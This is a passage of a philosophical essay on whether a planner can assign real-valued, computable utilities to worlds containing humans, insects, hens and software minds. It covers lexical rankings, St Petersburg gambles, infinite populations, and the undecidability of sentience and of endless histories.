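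These outcomes could instead be saving a human life, giving an insect a mild pleasure, and doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0 and saving the life is worth 1, the pleasure is worth some number b above 0. If b is one in a million, the planner should choose a certain insect pleasure over a one-in-two-million chance of saving the life. A strict lexical view forbids that choice. Making b smaller only changes the odds at which the planner should choose the pleasure. To fit the lexical view, b would have to be above 0 but below every positive chance of saving the life, and no real number meets both conditions. The lexical ranking violates the Archimedean condition.

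A function that records only the order of the gambles would not solve her problem. Chances vary continuously, so gambles over these three outcomes have the same dictionary structure as human welfare and insect pleasures, and the argument about fractions applies to them too.

A planner who wants real numbers could keep lexical priority for sure outcomes and relax it for small risks. Suppose she values saving a life at 1 and I insect pleasures at 0.001 × I/(I + 1 trillion). No number of pleasures outweighs a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a life, but more than a trillion outweigh a 1 in 2,000 chance. This ranking fits expected utility theory and seems more sensible than the strict view. But the second trillion pleasures add only a third as much value as the first trillion. Thomas's objection to Parfit's moderate lexical view, in the previous section, relied on the assumption that extra drab lives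 keep their full value. This function avoids the objection only by denying that extra insect pleasures keep theirs.

### Numbers that aren't real

The planner could also keep the strict view by giving each outcome a pair of numbers instead of a single real number, with (1, 0) for a human life and (0, 1) for an insect pleasure. To compare gambles, she averages each number separately, weighted by probability, and looks at the second averages only if the first are equal. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a life comes to (0.000001, 0), which ranks above a trillion insect pleasures at (0, 1 trillion).

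*Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) shows how to combine such a pair into one number, r + εs. Here ε is a positive infinitesimal, a number above 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Such numbers belong to extensions of the real numbers that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If an insect pleasure is worth ε, a trillion of them are worth 1 trillion × ε, which is still less than one millionth. Any positive infinitesimal gives the same ordering.

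Pairs and infinitesimals let the planner write down her view and calculate with it. Rizza cites a theorem by Skala that every complete, transitive ranking has a utility function in some extension of the real numbers. Lists of real numbers are less flexible, and Varma notes that for some rankings even an infinitely long list isn't enough. So when a ranking violates the Archimedean condition, the planner can't represent it with a *real-valued* utility function, but that may not matter much to her.

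The strict view itself is harder to accept. Almost anything the planner does slightly changes somebody's risk of dying, if only because a delivery van has to make another trip. The planner would therefore make nearly every choice on the first number alone, and insects would almost never affect a decision, even though the view counts them.

### A gamble over ever better minds

The planner also has to decide what to do if there is no limit to how well off a mind could be. Let the lifetime welfare of an ordinary human be 1, and suppose engineers could build a mind with a lifetime welfare of 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of two. A machine flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the machine builds one mind with a welfare of 2ⁿ.

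The chance of a mind with welfare 2 is 1/2, the chance of one with welfare 4 is 1/4, and so on, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected welfare. If the machine built nothing unless heads came within the first 50 flips, the gamble would be worth 50. The full gamble is better than that, and the same is true for any other cutoff, so the full gamble is better than every mind it could produce.

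This is a version of the St Petersburg paradox, which is usually about money. Russell and Isaacs show that the gamble can't have infinite value either. An outcome better than every finite amount of welfare would be better than whatever the machine was going to build, so it would be better than the gamble. Every outcome is therefore either worse or better than the gamble, and inventing new kinds of number won't produce one that is equally good.

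Even if the planner accepts that no finite amount of welfare matches the machine's value, Russell and Isaacs argue that people who value gambles this way make choices that are bad by their own standards. In a version of their lottery ticket example, the planner controls machine A, and another funder offers to swap it for an identical machine B with its own coin, plus 100 units of welfare for some humans. Travelling to sign the papers would reduce welfare by 50 units, but the swap would still be a net gain of 50, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that B's first heads came on the fourth flip, so B will build a mind with a welfare of 16. The swap is now worth 116 units, and she values machine A, whose coin nobody has flipped yet, more than that. She keeps A, and the 50 units are lost for nothing.

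The same thing would have happened whatever result B's coin had given, because any result is finite. A planner who foresees this might decide to stay at home, but in a variant of the story she would give up 50 units to avoid hearing a result.

The planner's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are split into a numbered list of cases. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it should be at least as good overall, and strictly better if it is strictly better in any of them. The planner prefers A given any result for B, and prefers B given any result for A, so the principle requires her to prefer each machine to the other.

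Most decision theorists accept the same principle for finite lists of cases. The main arguments for this finite version are that violating it leads people to choose badly and to avoid free information. Russell and Isaacs point out that these arguments work just as well for infinite lists. A planner could reject both versions, but she would then lose much of the case for maximising expected utility.

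Ignoring gambles with infinitely many possible results doesn't solve her problem. If she thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that she faces one, her expected total welfare is still infinite.

### What the principle allows

Russell and Isaacs work out exactly which complete, transitive rankings of gambles satisfy the infinite version of the principle. For each such ranking, one can represent every outcome by a finite or infinite sequence of real numbers between −1 and 1. To compare two gambles, one compares the averages of their outcomes' first numbers, then the averages of the second numbers if the first averages tie, and so on.

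Maggie passes this test, because nothing in her ranking keeps doubling in value. The strict lexical view about humans and insects passes too, as long as the planner caps how much human welfare and insect pleasure can each count. The total view fails if total welfare has no limit.

An endless series of tiers of minds, each infinitely better than the last, also fails. A gamble with some chance of reaching every tier would be better than each of its possible outcomes, because it always offers a chance of something infinitely better than that outcome. A lexical planner therefore needs a highest tier, even though an open class might always contain another kind of mind that seems to deserve a higher one. An endless series of less and less important tiers doesn't cause this problem.

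### Ordinary minds in unlimited numbers

Limiting how good one life can be doesn't remove the difficulty, because there might be no limit to how many lives a world could contain. *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) shows this using beings who all have the same welfare level.

In Goodsell's example, God flips a coin until it lands tails, counts the flips, and then presses either a red or a blue button at random. The representative of Saturn has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ Saturnians, where n is the number of flips. The planner has to set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ Jovians. If she picks red, exactly one planet will get new inhabitants, while if she picks blue, either both will or neither will.

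| Beings created | Chance if she picks red | Chance if she picks blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The remaining rows also match, so the only difference is that red gives a half chance of creating two beings where blue gives a half chance of creating nobody. If two more lives at this level make the world better, red is better.

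But every possible Jovian and Saturnian has the same chance of existing either way, and would have the same welfare. So red and blue are equally good according to Anteriority, a principle Goodsell takes from McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas. Under this principle, two gambles are equally good overall if they give each possible being the same chance of existing and the same chances of each level of welfare. Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false, because keeping it would mean denying that a gamble with better chances of better outcomes is better.

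The case also undermines separability, which a planner with an open list seemed almost to need in practice. Her best choice on Jupiter depends on which button Saturn's representative set, even though nothing she does affects any Saturnian.

Goodsell shows that Anteriority is safe in this respect if only finitely many possible beings have a chance of existing, but it still conflicts with adding up welfare if there is no limit to how good a life can be. Suppose Ann and Bob certainly exist, and each has a 1/2 chance of welfare 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. If they always get the same welfare as each other, their total is 4, 8, 16 and so on. Now suppose instead that one of them, chosen at random, gets 2, while the other has a 1/2 chance of 4, a 1/4 chance of 8 and so on. Each of them has the same chances as before, but their total is now 6, 10, 18 and so on, which is 2 higher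 than before with the same probabilities.

Goodsell based this example on *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. They prove that when payoffs resemble those of the St Petersburg game, someone with coherent preferences can't always be indifferent between two gambles that offer the same chances of the same payoffs.

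### The price of a bounded function

A bounded utility function stays between two fixed numbers, however good or bad the world becomes. Suppose the planner scores worlds with total welfare T above zero at T/(T + 100). This ranks them in the same order as the total view does, but no world scores more than 1. If nothing else exists, the machine that builds ever better minds is now only about as good as a guaranteed mind with a welfare of 6.6.

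Russell and Isaacs find most of the usual arguments for bounded functions unconvincing. One appeals to the intuition that it is absurd to give up a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, but intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. In one experiment, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others did to save 2,000. They also reject the argument that boundedness makes the theory easier to use, since the aim is to find out which preferences are rational.

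Bounded functions also forbid preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose Methuselah would give up a certain dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension is long enough. If his utility can't rise more than 1 above its present level and a dollar adds a millionth, he must prefer the dollar to any chance below one in a million, however long the extension. The philosopher Vann McGee objects that anyone with a bounded function must at some point be willing to give up a thousand years of bliss in the distant future for a Snickers bar today. His argument assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same amount of utility whatever else happens.

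In moral cases, other beings bear the consequences. If a world is already bad enough, a bounded function gives almost no weight to another billion beings in agony. Russell and Isaacs find versions of the Methuselah argument that involve saving many people from harm especially hard to dismiss, and admit they aren't sure what to think.

A bounded function also causes a problem when nobody knows how many moral patients exist. Suppose one option certainly raises total welfare by 10 and another has an even chance of raising it by 21. If utility is T/(T + 100) and nobody else exists, the certain gain is worth 0.091 and the gamble 0.087. If undiscovered minds elsewhere already have a total welfare of 1,000, the certain gain is worth 0.00082 and the gamble 0.00085, so the planner should take the gamble. The total view with a bounded function therefore has the same awkward defect as the average view,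 because a small local choice can depend on distant minds that the planner can't affect.

A bounded function is probably still the best choice for a planner who insists on a real number for every gamble. She can set the bound so high that the function is nearly linear over everything she expects to encounter, so the strange results arise only in extreme cases. But no fact about welfare determines where the bound should be.

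### Worlds with infinitely many patients

So far, every world has contained finitely many beings. Economists have studied infinite populations for decades, usually as an endless series of generations. They describe each world as an infinite list of welfare levels and look for rankings that meet two conditions.

- Finite anonymity: if finitely many individuals exchange welfare levels, the new world is exactly as good as the old one.
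- The Pareto principle: if at least one individual is better off and nobody is worse off, the world is better.

No real-valued function can satisfy both conditions, though they look harmless. Economists already knew this for continuous functions, roughly those where small changes in welfare never cause jumps in value. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, Basu and Mitra (2003) proved it without assuming continuity.

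The argument about fractions that ruled out a function for the dictionary ordering also works here. We can number the individuals and pair each with a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction has a partner. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let the r-world be the one where everybody whose fraction is below r has welfare 1 and everybody else has 0. By the Pareto principle, raising one more individual, Carol, from 0 to 1 makes the r-world better, so any utility function must leave a gap between the numbers for the original and improved worlds.

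For any larger number s, infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so infinitely many individuals are at 1 in the s-world but at 0 in the r-world. If Carol is at 1 in the s-world, the Pareto principle ranks the s-world above the improved r-world. If she isn't, we can swap her level in the improved r-world with that of one of those individuals. By finite anonymity, the swapped world is exactly as good as the improved r-world, and the Pareto principle ranks the s-world above it. So the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number would therefore need a separate gap containing its own fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions.

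The planner can get a real-valued function by dropping finite anonymity. If welfare lies between 0 and 1, she can multiply the first individual's welfare by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, the third's by 1/8 and so on, and add up the results. This satisfies the Pareto principle, but it makes the first individual count twice as much as the second only because of their places in the list. One might defend this as a discount for time when the list is of generations, but the order is arbitrary when the list is of hens, humans and programs scattered through space.

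### Rankings that nobody can write down

She might give up on a function and settle for a complete ranking. Such a ranking exists if we assume the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one item from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. But Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that the existence of a complete, transitive ranking with both properties cannot be proved or disproved from the axioms behind almost all formal economics, and that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking even if it exists.

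Zame argues that any such ranking would give rise to a non-measurable set, a set of real numbers so irregular that nobody can consistently assign it a length. Greinecker and Nielsen later found a counterexample to one of Zame's theorems, but they say the rest of the paper, including its core results, is unaffected.

Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when infinitely many individuals are better off. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) reports his proof that a complete ranking satisfying this principle and anonymity implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Proving that such a collection exists requires some form of the axiom of choice.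 The paper adds that a complete ranking requires strictly more of that axiom than either a non-measurable or a non-Ramsey set does.

Weakening the Pareto principle even further mostly doesn't help the planner. *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) reports that Zame's result holds even if the principle applies only when every individual is better off, provided welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) considers a version for improvements that reach a substantial share of the population, and finds that there is still no real-valued function and no explicit ranking.

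*On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) gives one of the few positive results. Its version of the Pareto principle applies only to improvements that reach all but a vanishing share of the population. An explicit complete ranking is then possible if and only if there are finitely many welfare levels. A scale of, say, a million levels might be acceptable for humans, but it is harder to defend for an open class of minds, where there may always be one that is better off than any before.

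Concern for equality can cause the same trouble without any Pareto principle. Under Strong Equity, a world gets better when a worse-off individual gains and a better-off one loses, provided the first stays worse off and nobody else is affected. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) proves that, with just eight welfare levels, the existence of a real-valued function satisfying Strong Equity would imply the existence of a non-Ramsey set. So even if such a function exists for infinite populations, an egalitarian planner can't write down a formula for it.

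The planner can use an explicit ranking if she accepts that it will leave some pairs of worlds unranked. For example, she can compare two infinite worlds by adding up everyone's gains and losses in moving from one to the other. If Carol gains 5, Dave loses 3 and everyone else is unaffected, the change is an improvement of 2, however many others there are. But when infinitely many beings gain and infinitely many lose, the total gain and the total loss may both be infinite, and then the rule can't rank the two worlds.

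Risk makes infinite populations harder still. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, imagine a hotel whose guests belong to a red team and a blue team. Each team has cohorts of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2 to the power of n² people in cohort n. The game ends the first time a coin lands heads.

- In One Team Wins, a separate coin picks a team. If the first heads comes on flip n, everyone in cohort n of that team gets a cake.
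- In Both Teams Can Win, nobody gets a cake if the first flip is heads. If the first heads comes on flip n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets one.

Each guest has the same chance of a cake in either game. For people in the first cohort, it is 1 in 4. The games are equally good for everybody, so they seem equally good overall. But the guests always get more cakes in One Team Wins: 2 instead of none if heads comes on the first flip, 16 instead of 4 if it comes on the second, and 512 instead of 32 if it comes on the third. The planner has to deny either that gambles are equally good when they are equally good for each individual, or that an option is better when it is certain to turn out better. Limiting individual welfare doesn't resolve this conflict, because no guest gets more than one cake.

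### Whether the planner has to consider infinite worlds

One reply is that nobody's choices affect infinitely many beings. In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue that our decisions can affect only a finite amount of value, unless physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Nothing travels faster than light, so most of the universe is out of our reach, and a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information.

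If this is right, the planner can ignore everything beyond her reach and add up the differences her options make, which gives an ordinary real number. That seems good enough for almost any real decision, but it doesn't give her a function that ranks all possible worlds, since some pairs of infinite worlds differ in infinitely many places. This method also requires separability, to justify leaving out the unaffected beings, and certainty that current physics is right about the limits on what she can affect. If she gives even a tiny probability to unlimited effects, she has to include them in her calculation.

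Hong and Russell note that physicists take seriously the hypothesis that space is infinite, in which case there are almost certainly infinitely many people. That there are infinitely many actual people doesn't follow from there being infinitely many *possible* minds. Goodsell, for example, assumes infinitely many possible people but a finite population in every outcome.

A planner who accepts an open class of minds can therefore consistently hold that every possible world is finite. The theorems of Basu and Mitra, Zame and Lauwers then don't apply. If each world also has a finite description, she can go through the worlds one by one and assign each a fraction that preserves the ranking. The red and blue buttons would still be a problem, because that gamble can be built from finite worlds as long as there is no limit on their size.

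## Testing whether the function can be computed

To assign numbers to finite worlds by computer, the planner needs a program that takes descriptions of any two worlds and determines which is better. The program must use a general rule because a table can't list infinitely many possible worlds.

### What the program has to work out

How hard this is depends on what the descriptions contain. If a description is a finished record of everything that happened in a world, the program has to recognise the moral patients in it and work out how well their lives went. If a description gives only the starting conditions, such as code that somebody is about to run, the program also has to predict what will happen. Choosing the best available action is a separate task, and it can be impossible even for someone who can value every outcome.

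Option C is easy by this standard because its 10,000 copies share the same code. Computability matters only if the planner wants a single procedure that works for every possible program.

If no program can compute the function, better hardware is unlikely to help. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends the view that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could calculate any function that a physical system can. Quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though much more slowly. Nobody can prove this view, but if it's right, even a superintelligent machine couldn't compute an uncomputable function.

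### A sentient program that may never start

Suppose the planner counts all and only sentient beings, and wants to test whether any given program will ever produce one. We can show that no program can do this.

A very simple machine can look for positive whole-number solutions to an equation by trying every combination in turn and stopping when it finds one that works. Given x² = 2y² + 1, it stops at x = 3 and y = 2. Given x² = 2y², it runs forever, because the square root of 2 isn't a fraction. The machine presumably feels nothing whether or not it stops.

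If the machine is connected to a program that is sentient when it runs, and that program starts only if the search stops, the combined system will produce a sentient being if and only if the equation has a solution. A general test for future sentience would then determine which equations of this kind have solutions. But in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no program can determine this for every polynomial equation. So no program can test for future sentience in every case.

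This is a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. An arbitrary program might already be sentient while the planner waits for it to stop, and using equations avoids this gap in the argument. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) also starts from equations and gives a computer-checked proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

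The argument doesn't depend on sentient software, because if only animals can feel, the search could switch on an incubator full of hens' eggs instead. The argument also doesn't depend on any mystery about consciousness, because a planner with a perfect theory of sentience could still be unable to predict whether the incubator will ever switch on.

*Life, The Mind, and Everything* (2016) tries to show that consciousness itself is undecidable. Its argument uses a program that checks whether another program exhibits consciousness, and then does so itself only if the answer is no. If this program checks its own code, a "no" makes it conscious and a "yes" leaves it unconscious, so either answer is wrong. The paper concludes that machine consciousness is either impossible or undetectable by a non-conscious machine. The qualification "non-conscious" is needed because "yes" would be correct if the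 checking were itself a conscious process.

The paper also infers that any theory of material consciousness would be incomplete. This is true in the sense that no theory could settle every case, but the same is true of anything a program can switch on, such as a lamp. A theory could still specify exactly which physical states are conscious.

### Questions with a time limit and one-sided tests

The planner can avoid the halting problem by setting a deadline. To find out whether a program will produce a sentient being within its first trillion steps, she can run it for a trillion steps and look. She can also search a finished record of a finite history. In both cases she still needs a rule for recognising sentience, and running the program may create the being she was worried about.

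She could also settle for a test that sometimes returns "don't know". Yudkowsky proposes one in *Nonperson Predicates* for AI systems that try to predict human behaviour. The most accurate model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person too. A system that tried trillions of such models and deleted the wrong ones might then kill trillions of people.

Yudkowsky's test returns 1 for every person, and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the program isn't a person, but a program that gets a 1 may or may not be one. *Mindcrime introduction* calls these results "Not a person" and "Don't know". One can combine several such tests, because a 0 from any of them is enough to show that the program isn't a person.

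A test that always returns 1 is trivial to write, and Yudkowsky admits he has nothing better. A useful test would have to clear some very complex programs as nonpersons, including ones that model humans well enough for practical purposes. Butnaru adds in a comment that the test must not itself commit "mindcrime", meaning creating and mistreating minds inside a computation. The test therefore can't run the program to see whether a mind appears.

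No one-sided test can clear every harmless program. If one did, the planner could take any equation, run the search for a solution, and at the same time test the combined system from the previous example. Either the search would find a solution or the test would clear the system, so she could always find out whether the equation had a solution, which is impossible. Every one-sided test must also miss infinitely many harmless programs, because if it missed only finitely many, she could add them to it as a table, and the new test would clear every harmless program.

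The planner's test would also have to be stricter than Yudkowsky's, because a hen probably isn't a person but can still suffer. If the test returned 0, she could set v at zero, but if it returned "don't know", she would have no number to use. Tests like this are better suited to deciding which programs engineers may run than to calculating a utility function.

### Rice's theorem

The trick with the equation works for many other questions about programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of testing whether a program adds one to every number it receives. For any equation, we can write a program that searches for a solution, then adds one to its input if the search succeeds. If the equation has no solution, the program never answers. A general test for adding one would therefore reveal which equations have solutions.

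Rice's theorem extends this result to every property that some computable functions have and others lack. No program can determine in every case whether a given program computes a function with such a property. The function a program computes is defined by which output, if any, the program gives for each input.

Rice's theorem applies to sentience if sentience depends only on the function a program computes, and if some programs are sentient and others aren't. But two programs could give identical replies in every conversation of up to an hour, even if one works out its replies in much the same way as a human brain and the other looks them up in an enormous table. If only the first feels anything, sentience depends on how a program is built, and the theorem doesn't apply.

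Fox calls the first kind of property semantic and the second kind syntactic. Some syntactic properties are easy to test, such as having a certain number of internal states. Others are undecidable even though Rice's theorem doesn't cover them. One example is the property of having an even number of instructions and adding one to every input. Anyone who could test for it could also test for adding one, by giving any program with an odd number of instructions an extra instruction that does nothing. So if sentience depends on how a program is built, it might be decidable, but we'd need a precise theory of sentience to find out.

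A 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox replies that intelligence probably requires speed. If a chatbot took a year to answer each question, people would think it less intelligent than a fast one, even if both computed the same function. This reply works less well for sentience, since a pain that unfolds a thousand times more slowly might still be a pain.

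Even if the planner could recognise sentient code by reading it, she couldn't always tell whether that code would ever run. But Rice's theorem and the halting problem don't prevent her from deciding particular cases. She could require engineers to write programs in a restricted form, for instance without open-ended searches, and refuse to run anything else.

### Histories that never end

A different problem arises when the input is an endless history. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* criticises a view it calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each complete physical state of the universe, and some program can compute it. If the agent cares about consciousness, the function must detect consciousness from facts about particles.

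Demski represents a world as an endless string of 0s and 1s. For the function to be computable, a program must be able to read the string and give the world's utility to any precision we ask for. The program has to stop, so it can read only a finite beginning of the string. Any other world whose string begins the same way must therefore get nearly the same utility, which means the function must be continuous.

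In Demski's example, a button is worth 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. The planner's function could similarly give a world −1 if a being is ever tormented and 0 otherwise. A sequence of digits can represent the world's days, with 1 for each day with torment and 0 for each day without.

Suppose a program could compute this function to within 0.1. If its input is the string with only 0s, it must read some number of days, say 500, and then print a number close to 0. If its input is instead a string with a 1 on day 501 and 0s everywhere else, it reads the same 500 days and prints the same number, but the correct answer is −1. Reading more days doesn't help, because the torment could always come later.

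Giving the planner a finite description of the endless world, in the form of its laws and starting conditions, doesn't solve this. She no longer needs to read an endless string, but she has to predict whether torment will ever occur, which is another form of the halting problem.

Discounting later times makes the function computable. Suppose torment on day 1 lowers utility by 1/2, torment on day 2 by 1/4, torment on day 3 by 1/8 and so on. Torment after day 10 can lower utility by at most 1/1,024 in total, so a program can compute the utility to within a thousandth from the first ten days. If the planner has the laws instead of the string, she can run them for ten days.

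This discount rate is unreasonably steep, but a gentler one also works. At 1% a year, about the first 458 years carry 99% of the total weight. But torment 1,000 years from now would count only about 1/23,000 as much as the same torment today. If a being's suffering matters for its own sake, it is hard to see why its date should make that much difference, and making the function easier to compute isn't a moral reason to discount it.

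A known end date would also be enough. If we could show from physics that nothing can feel anything after a certain year, a program could stop reading at that year. Knowing only that all suffering will end at some time isn't enough, because the program would have no date at which to stop.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

Demski would instead drop the requirement that an agent be able to evaluate whole worlds. In a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns values directly to events, such as "a hen is tormented tomorrow". An event doesn't have to be a set of complete worlds, and there may be no complete worlds, because one could always add more detail to a description. The values only have to be consistent with one another. If an event can happen in two ways, its value must be the average of the two ways' values, weighted by how likely each is.

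Suppose the planner thinks there is a 1/2 chance that torment never happens, a 1/4 chance that it first happens on day 1, a 1/8 chance that it first happens on day 2, and so on. Torment is worth −1 no matter when it first happens. At the start, the expected value of the future is −1/2. After one day without torment it rises to −1/3, after two days to −1/5, and after three to −1/9. A program can easily compute these expected values, although no program can compute the value of every endless history.

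A review printed under the post describes a case where this fails. Someone chooses a program by flipping coins, and the button gets pressed on day n if that program stops after exactly n steps. In the planner's version, torment happens on that day instead. She can calculate the chance of torment on any particular day, but the chance that it *ever* happens is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. She can get better lower estimates by running more programs, but she can't in general tell how far below the true number they are.

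Moving from worlds to events therefore helps only if the planner's probabilities are simple enough. Some famous ways of assigning probabilities aren't simple enough, including Solomonoff's prior, which the next section covers.

The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones before generalising. That is reasonable advice for a theory of agents, but even an ordinary goal like "no being is ever tormented" may need an uncomputable function. Demski replies that the computability requirement was partly meant to illustrate the contrast between the two views, and that one could drop it and still define utility on worlds.

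Demski goes further and suggests replacing the utility function with estimates that an agent can revise in any way, as long as nobody can easily exploit them through a series of bets. This condition, based on a theory called logical induction, doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs about uncomputable matters will ever become correct. In the button case, an agent that gains something by waiting might never press the button while always believing that it eventually will. A planner who keeps postponing a rescue could make the same mistake while remaining coherent.

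### Whether the ranking is to blame

A utility function might be uncomputable because the ranking is uncomputable or because the step from the ranking to numbers is. In the torment example, the ranking is uncomputable. To rank the history without torment above one with torment on day 501, a program would have to establish that the first history never contains torment, which it can't do by checking a finite number of days.

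In *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong (1996) prove that every computable preference has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function represents a computable preference. They consider a consumer choosing between bundles of goods, where a program can produce the digits of each amount. They call a preference computable if some program answers "yes" exactly when the first of two bundles is better. If the first bundle isn't better, the program may run forever.

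The program can run forever because it can't always confirm a tie. If two bundles contain 0.333… and 0.333… kilos of rice, it can keep comparing digits without finding a difference, but one might still appear later. Richter and Wong therefore had to build their utility function using only strict preferences. They also point out that a computable preference must be continuous, so a small enough change to two bundles can't reverse a strict preference between them.

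This rules out the dictionary ordering from the previous section, in which insect pleasures only break ties in human welfare. If only computable amounts are allowed, that ordering has a real-valued utility function, because the worlds can be put in a numbered list. But no program can compute the function, because the program would have to confirm exact ties. Rounding human welfare before describing the worlds solves this problem too, since a program can compare rounded numbers exactly.

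A computable utility function doesn't guarantee that the planner can compute the best choice. Richter and Wong cite known examples in which a consumer has a computable utility function and a budget but no computable best bundle. They prove that a computable best bundle exists whenever any mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. This condition might not hold for the planner. If she splits her money between a clinic and a hen barn, she may end up with two half-finished buildings that help nobody.

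The link between rankings and functions also depends on the setting. In *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem*, Bridges and Richman (1991) showed that Debreu's theorem on the existence of utility functions has a counterexample in recursive mathematics, which is based on what programs can compute. Richter and Wong claim only that computable preferences and computable utilities are essentially the same in some interesting spaces, so we can't assume this holds for every possible collection of worlds.

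### Finding utilities from choices between gambles

Lopez-Wild proves a similar result for gambles. It provides a method for finding utilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not. The proof assumes that, for any simple gamble, one program can list everything better than it and another can list everything worse. A program can then compute the utilities from the ranking.

Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The planner can run two searches at once, one checking whether A is better than a 30% chance of the best outcome and the other checking whether A is worse than a 40% chance. At least one of these must be true, because A's utility can't be both 0.3 or less and 0.4 or more, so one search will succeed and narrow the range of A's possible utility. By repeating this with other pairs of chances, she can find the utility to any precision without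 having to confirm that two gambles are equally good.

The theorem applies only if the ranking is complete, so it doesn't cover cases where a human's gain and a hen's gain are incomparable. The ranking must also meet the Archimedean condition for every gamble, which excludes the total view if welfare has no upper limit. The chances must be known, as they are with dice but not with elections or with the sentience of an unfamiliar program. The converse is that a computable utility function always gives a ranking of the required kind. Lopez-Wild proves this only for certain well-behaved sets of outcomes and leaves the general case open.

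So when these conditions hold, turning a ranking into numbers doesn't make it uncomputable. To show that the planner's function is uncomputable, a sceptic will usually have to find the problem in the ranking of worlds itself, as we did with torment. Some of the rankings of infinite populations in the previous section have a more basic problem, because nobody can write them down.

Humans can have uncomputable values even if their brains are computable, though Demski had heard another researcher argue roughly the opposite. A computable brain can form the thought "nobody is ever tormented" and care whether it's true, even though it can't always find out.

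An uncomputable ranking could still be correct. Lopez-Wild quotes the decision theorist James Joyce, who treats expected utility as a theory of what makes choices right rather than a procedure for making them. If the planner's function is this kind of standard, uncomputability means she can't always know whether she has met it, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

### Computable but too slow

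A planner can run out of time even if its utility function is computable. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input in several kinds of moral problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose an oracle instantly tells the planner the value of anything she might do. If she has n possible actions and can take only one, she needs n questions. If she can take up to two, she needs about n² questions at most. But if she can take any number and their effects interact, she has to ask about every combination, as in the earlier search through 2¹⁰⁰ groups. Order can matter too, since moving hens into a barn before repairing its ventilation is worse than moving them in afterwards.

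| Possible actions | Combinations | Combinations in every possible order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Without an oracle, she also has to predict the effects. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events influence which others and how strongly. Stenseke's example has eight events, which link a public holiday to staff shortages, stress, a runaway trolley and the people it might hit. Exact probabilities are easy to calculate for small networks and simple chains of causes. For networks in general, calculating them is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose answers we can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

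The planner's situation might also change while she acts, and she can't observe everything that matters. She sees how hens behave but not how they feel. A program can find the best strategy if the problem lasts a limited number of steps, though this is probably even harder than the network calculations. If the problem goes on forever, no program can find the best strategy in every case. Discounting helps here too, because the planner can ignore everything after the point where it could make only a tiny difference. She can then find a strategy that is nearly the best, but the calculation might be impractically long.

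Some problems are too hard to solve even approximately. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where each child's mood can change while nobody is watching. For problems of this type, it is intractable in general even to tell whether the best possible strategy achieves anything.

Following rules can take much less computation than maximizing utility. Stenseke reports a study by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to check whether a plan is morally permissible. If the theory only forbids certain types of action, the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan. For utilitarianism, the problem is as hard as finding the best strategy in a changing world for a limited number of steps. But checking for forbidden actions doesn't evaluate the plan's outcome, so a plan can pass and still leave thousands of hens in cages for no reason.

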